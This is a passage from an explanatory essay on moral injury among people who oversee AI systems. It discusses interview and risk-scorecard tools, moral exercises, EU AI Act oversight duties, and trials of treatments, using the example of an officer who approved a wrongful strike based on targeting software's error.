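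The clearest warning is about debriefing. According to Williamson and colleagues, a 2023 review of support after traumatic incidents at work found that no method was clearly better than the others and that generic debriefing was associated with worse outcomes. Staff were more willing to accept group sessions led by someone credible who knew their work. These findings do not show whether debriefing prevents moral injury. They are also not a reason for employers to drop technical reviews of what the software did, which are a different activity.

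People in oversight jobs need confidential care. Drone crews, for example, may hide symptoms from military doctors. Duque writes in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* that they also face stigma, because others in the armed forces often regard them as inferior to the pilots of crewed aircraft. Separating treatment from decisions about fitness for duty would make it easier to ask for help. But a therapist can't keep it secret if a patient who approves lethal strikes has become unable to judge them.

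An overseer can feel betrayed as well as guilty when an investigation examines only their actions. Williamson and colleagues warn that organisations do further harm when they claim to have learned from an event but don't carry out the recommendations. After a wrongful strike, investigators should therefore also ask who chose the software, what error rate that person accepted, and how much time the overseer had. The evidence that this would prevent moral injury is indirect, but these questions are also worth asking because the same decisions may cause another wrongful death.

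### Devitt's questions and workplace-risk tool

Devitt proposes two tools for finding such problems early. She adds questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an established interview technique in which researchers take someone through a decision point by point. Researchers ask whether the person felt responsible, free to apply their own considerations, and capable of making the decision. The aim is to find when any of these feelings changed and what changed them.

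Suppose researchers interview Nina after an exercise based on the strike that killed a teacher, in which software had merged two men's phone records. The answers and remedies below are invented.

| Topic | Question, in short | Nina's answer | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | When did you feel responsible, and when did you not? | "When I approved the strike, but not when the software identified the man." | Name someone who must confirm identities |
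| Agency | When did you stop feeling free to use your own judgement? | "When my commander asked why the queue was so long." | Let officers pause the queue |
| Capability | What did you feel unable to judge? | "Whether the phone records belonged to one man." | Show the original records and train officers to read them |

The other tool is a scorecard for AI risks at work, which researchers developed for the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales. Devitt adds military examples to it. One risk on the scorecard is that an organisation has no separate way to check the AI's predictions. Her example is a targeting system that drafts orders staff cannot verify before passing them up the chain of command.

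An entry for Nina's unit might list that risk and name the people it endangers, including civilians as well as the officers who approve strikes. The remedy could be for analysts to check 50 randomly chosen recommendations a week against the original intelligence. If 10 percent of all recommendations are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 percent

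The commander would almost certainly learn of the problem in the first week if the analysts could recognise an error.

Both tools are proposals, and Devitt reports no test of whether they reduce errors or moral injury. The interviews are probably more useful before deployment, as she recommends, because after a real death people have reason to deny that they felt in control. An employer could also use a completed scorecard to show that it knew of a risk without having to remove it.

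### Moral exercises

Another proposal is to train overseers' moral judgement. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) adapted a method from early monastic communities, which made decisions through reflection and attentive listening. Participants consider a proposed AI system and each write down the risks or recommendations that matter most to them. They then sit in a circle and take turns reading their notes aloud, without comment, while the others write down what they hear. Everyone picks someone else's recommendation, and in the full version small groups agree on a shortlist.

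Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students in Germany. The company session lasted four hours and was about an AI assistant the company was building. The employees rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 on average for stimulating ethical reflection, and the company used the results in developing the assistant. The other sessions lasted 90 minutes and left out the final group stage. At the research workshop, people tended to rely on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because the system was imaginary.

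The pilot studies show that people will take part and often enjoy it. The studies had no comparison group, and the participants were not working overseers. The researchers also did not test whether anyone became better at spotting errors or less distressed by them. Williamson and colleagues cite trials in health care in which ethics teaching and discussion of difficult cases did not significantly reduce moral distress. That result would be expected if the distress came from a lack of authority, since a nurse who reasons better about a case still cannot overrule the doctor.

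The method may also be hard to use in a hierarchy. Some employees thought reading in turn gave people a more equal voice, while others worried about speaking in front of managers. One suggested making the answers anonymous, which would probably be essential in a military unit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of the conditions for effective oversight into legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including certain systems for hiring, education, policing and border control.

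Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

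Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as the overseer's employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities.

These duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. They cover self-control mainly through the warning about over-reliance, and they don't address employers who reward overseers for speed.

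Neither article specifically protects the overseer's own mental health. A generous reading of "support" might include psychological care, and Article 14's reference to health is broad, but neither article limits workload or exposure to disturbing material. General EU workplace law, which has required employers to protect workers' health since 1989, is more likely to help the overseer.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

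The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect Nina or a drone crew even after those dates. It does not list content moderation as a high-risk use. Most of the evidence about moral injury and distress therefore comes from jobs that these oversight duties do not cover.

Soldiers may have some protection under other laws. Devitt cites a 2013 British Supreme Court ruling that a breach of the duty of care is easier to establish in decisions about training or equipment made before deployment than in decisions made in combat. Buying targeting software is a pre-deployment equipment decision, but the case was not about software or moral injury, so applying it here is an inference.

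### Trials of treatments

Some overseers will be injured whatever their employer does. Williamson and colleagues summarise 13 studies of treatments for moral injury and related problems, with between 11 and 102 people receiving the treatment in each. All but one of the studies involved serving or former military personnel. The best-known treatments include these:

| Treatment | People treated | Comparison | Main result |
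| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive disclosure | 62 US marines and sailors | Cognitive processing therapy | PTSD symptoms fell, and the two groups responded similarly |
| Enhanced adaptive disclosure | 89 US veterans | Present-centred therapy | PTSD, anger and difficulty functioning fell; alcohol misuse did not |
| Trauma-informed guilt reduction | 74 US veterans | Supportive care therapy | PTSD, depression and shame fell; quality of life did not change |
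| Impact of Killing | 17 US veterans | Control group | PTSD and distress improved; return to community life was no better than in the control group |
| Restore and Rebuild | 20 UK veterans | None | PTSD, depression, alcohol misuse and moral injury distress fell |

In adaptive disclosure, a patient relives the event in her imagination, then imagines a conversation with a forgiving moral authority. A sensor operator might imagine telling a grandfather she admired about the child she killed, and hearing his answer. The enhanced version adds mindfulness and compassion meditation. Guilt reduction therapy helps a patient see which values her guilt reflects and find other ways to live by them. Impact of Killing deals with self-forgiveness and making amends, so it is particularly relevant to people who have released weapons, but it had the smallest group in the table.

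Williamson and colleagues argue that standard PTSD treatments often work poorly for moral injury. Therapists commonly try to correct patients' mistaken beliefs about blame, which does little for someone who really was to blame. Repeatedly reliving the event may also deepen guilt and shame. Burback and colleagues likewise list guilt and shame among the reasons PTSD treatment often falls short. Yet in the trial with marines and sailors, cognitive processing therapy, a standard treatment, did about as well as adaptive disclosure. That result concerns PTSD symptoms, so adaptive disclosure might still be better for moral injury itself, but the trial result doesn't show that it is.

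The review gives the direction of most changes but not their size. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment* gives enough detail to calculate one. In a study of 33 American veterans, eight weekly sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to live by their values without first getting rid of painful feelings, reduced average scores for moral transgressions from 17.23 to 14.86. Dividing the change by the average spread of scores gives:

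(17.23 − 14.86) / 6.52 ≈ 0.36

The effect was fairly small and did not last. The study had no comparison group, so some of the veterans might have improved without therapy. The score is also an odd measure of success because it concerns events the veterans had already experienced. Treatment can't undo a transgression, so a lower score presumably means the veterans had come to see the events differently.

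Spiritual treatments have had mixed results. In one trial, a chaplain-led programme called Building Spiritual Strength and an ordinary group therapy both reduced PTSD symptoms, but the chaplain-led programme was more helpful for people troubled about their relationship with a higher power. The programme may be less suitable for people without religious beliefs.

The newest projects provide little evidence so far. *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* (O'Brien, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for developing a group therapy but reports no results. *Adapting MOVED as a web-based moral elevation intervention for veterans with PTSD* (McGuire, Riera and Lascano, 2025) describes revisions to an online programme after a pilot, in preparation for a trial of whether it works. The programme uses moral elevation, the uplifting feeling people get from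 seeing others act well.

Despite these gaps, there is good reason to offer treatment to overseers with severe guilt now, without waiting for a perfect trial. *Trauma-related guilt as a mediator between post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal ideation*, which followed people over time, found that guilt accounted for part of the link between PTSD symptoms and suicidal thoughts.

### Why treatment cannot replace changing the job

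Williamson and colleagues caution that it is uncertain how well psychological treatment works while the harmful events continue. Someone still in the job may get through each shift by not thinking about the harm, while therapy requires her to think about it. They advise giving treatment, ideally, when there is no risk of further moral injury. For an overseer, that could mean moving her to other work or fixing the system before treatment starts.

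Treatment also relies on reassurances that may stop being true. After the strike on the teacher, a therapist can honestly tell Nina that she could not have known about the merged phone records. If she recovers and returns to the same software, she will know that it sometimes confuses two men with the same name. Approving another such file without checking may then be reckless. If the software still gives her no way to check, she will have to choose between refusing the work and approving strikes she has good reason to doubt.
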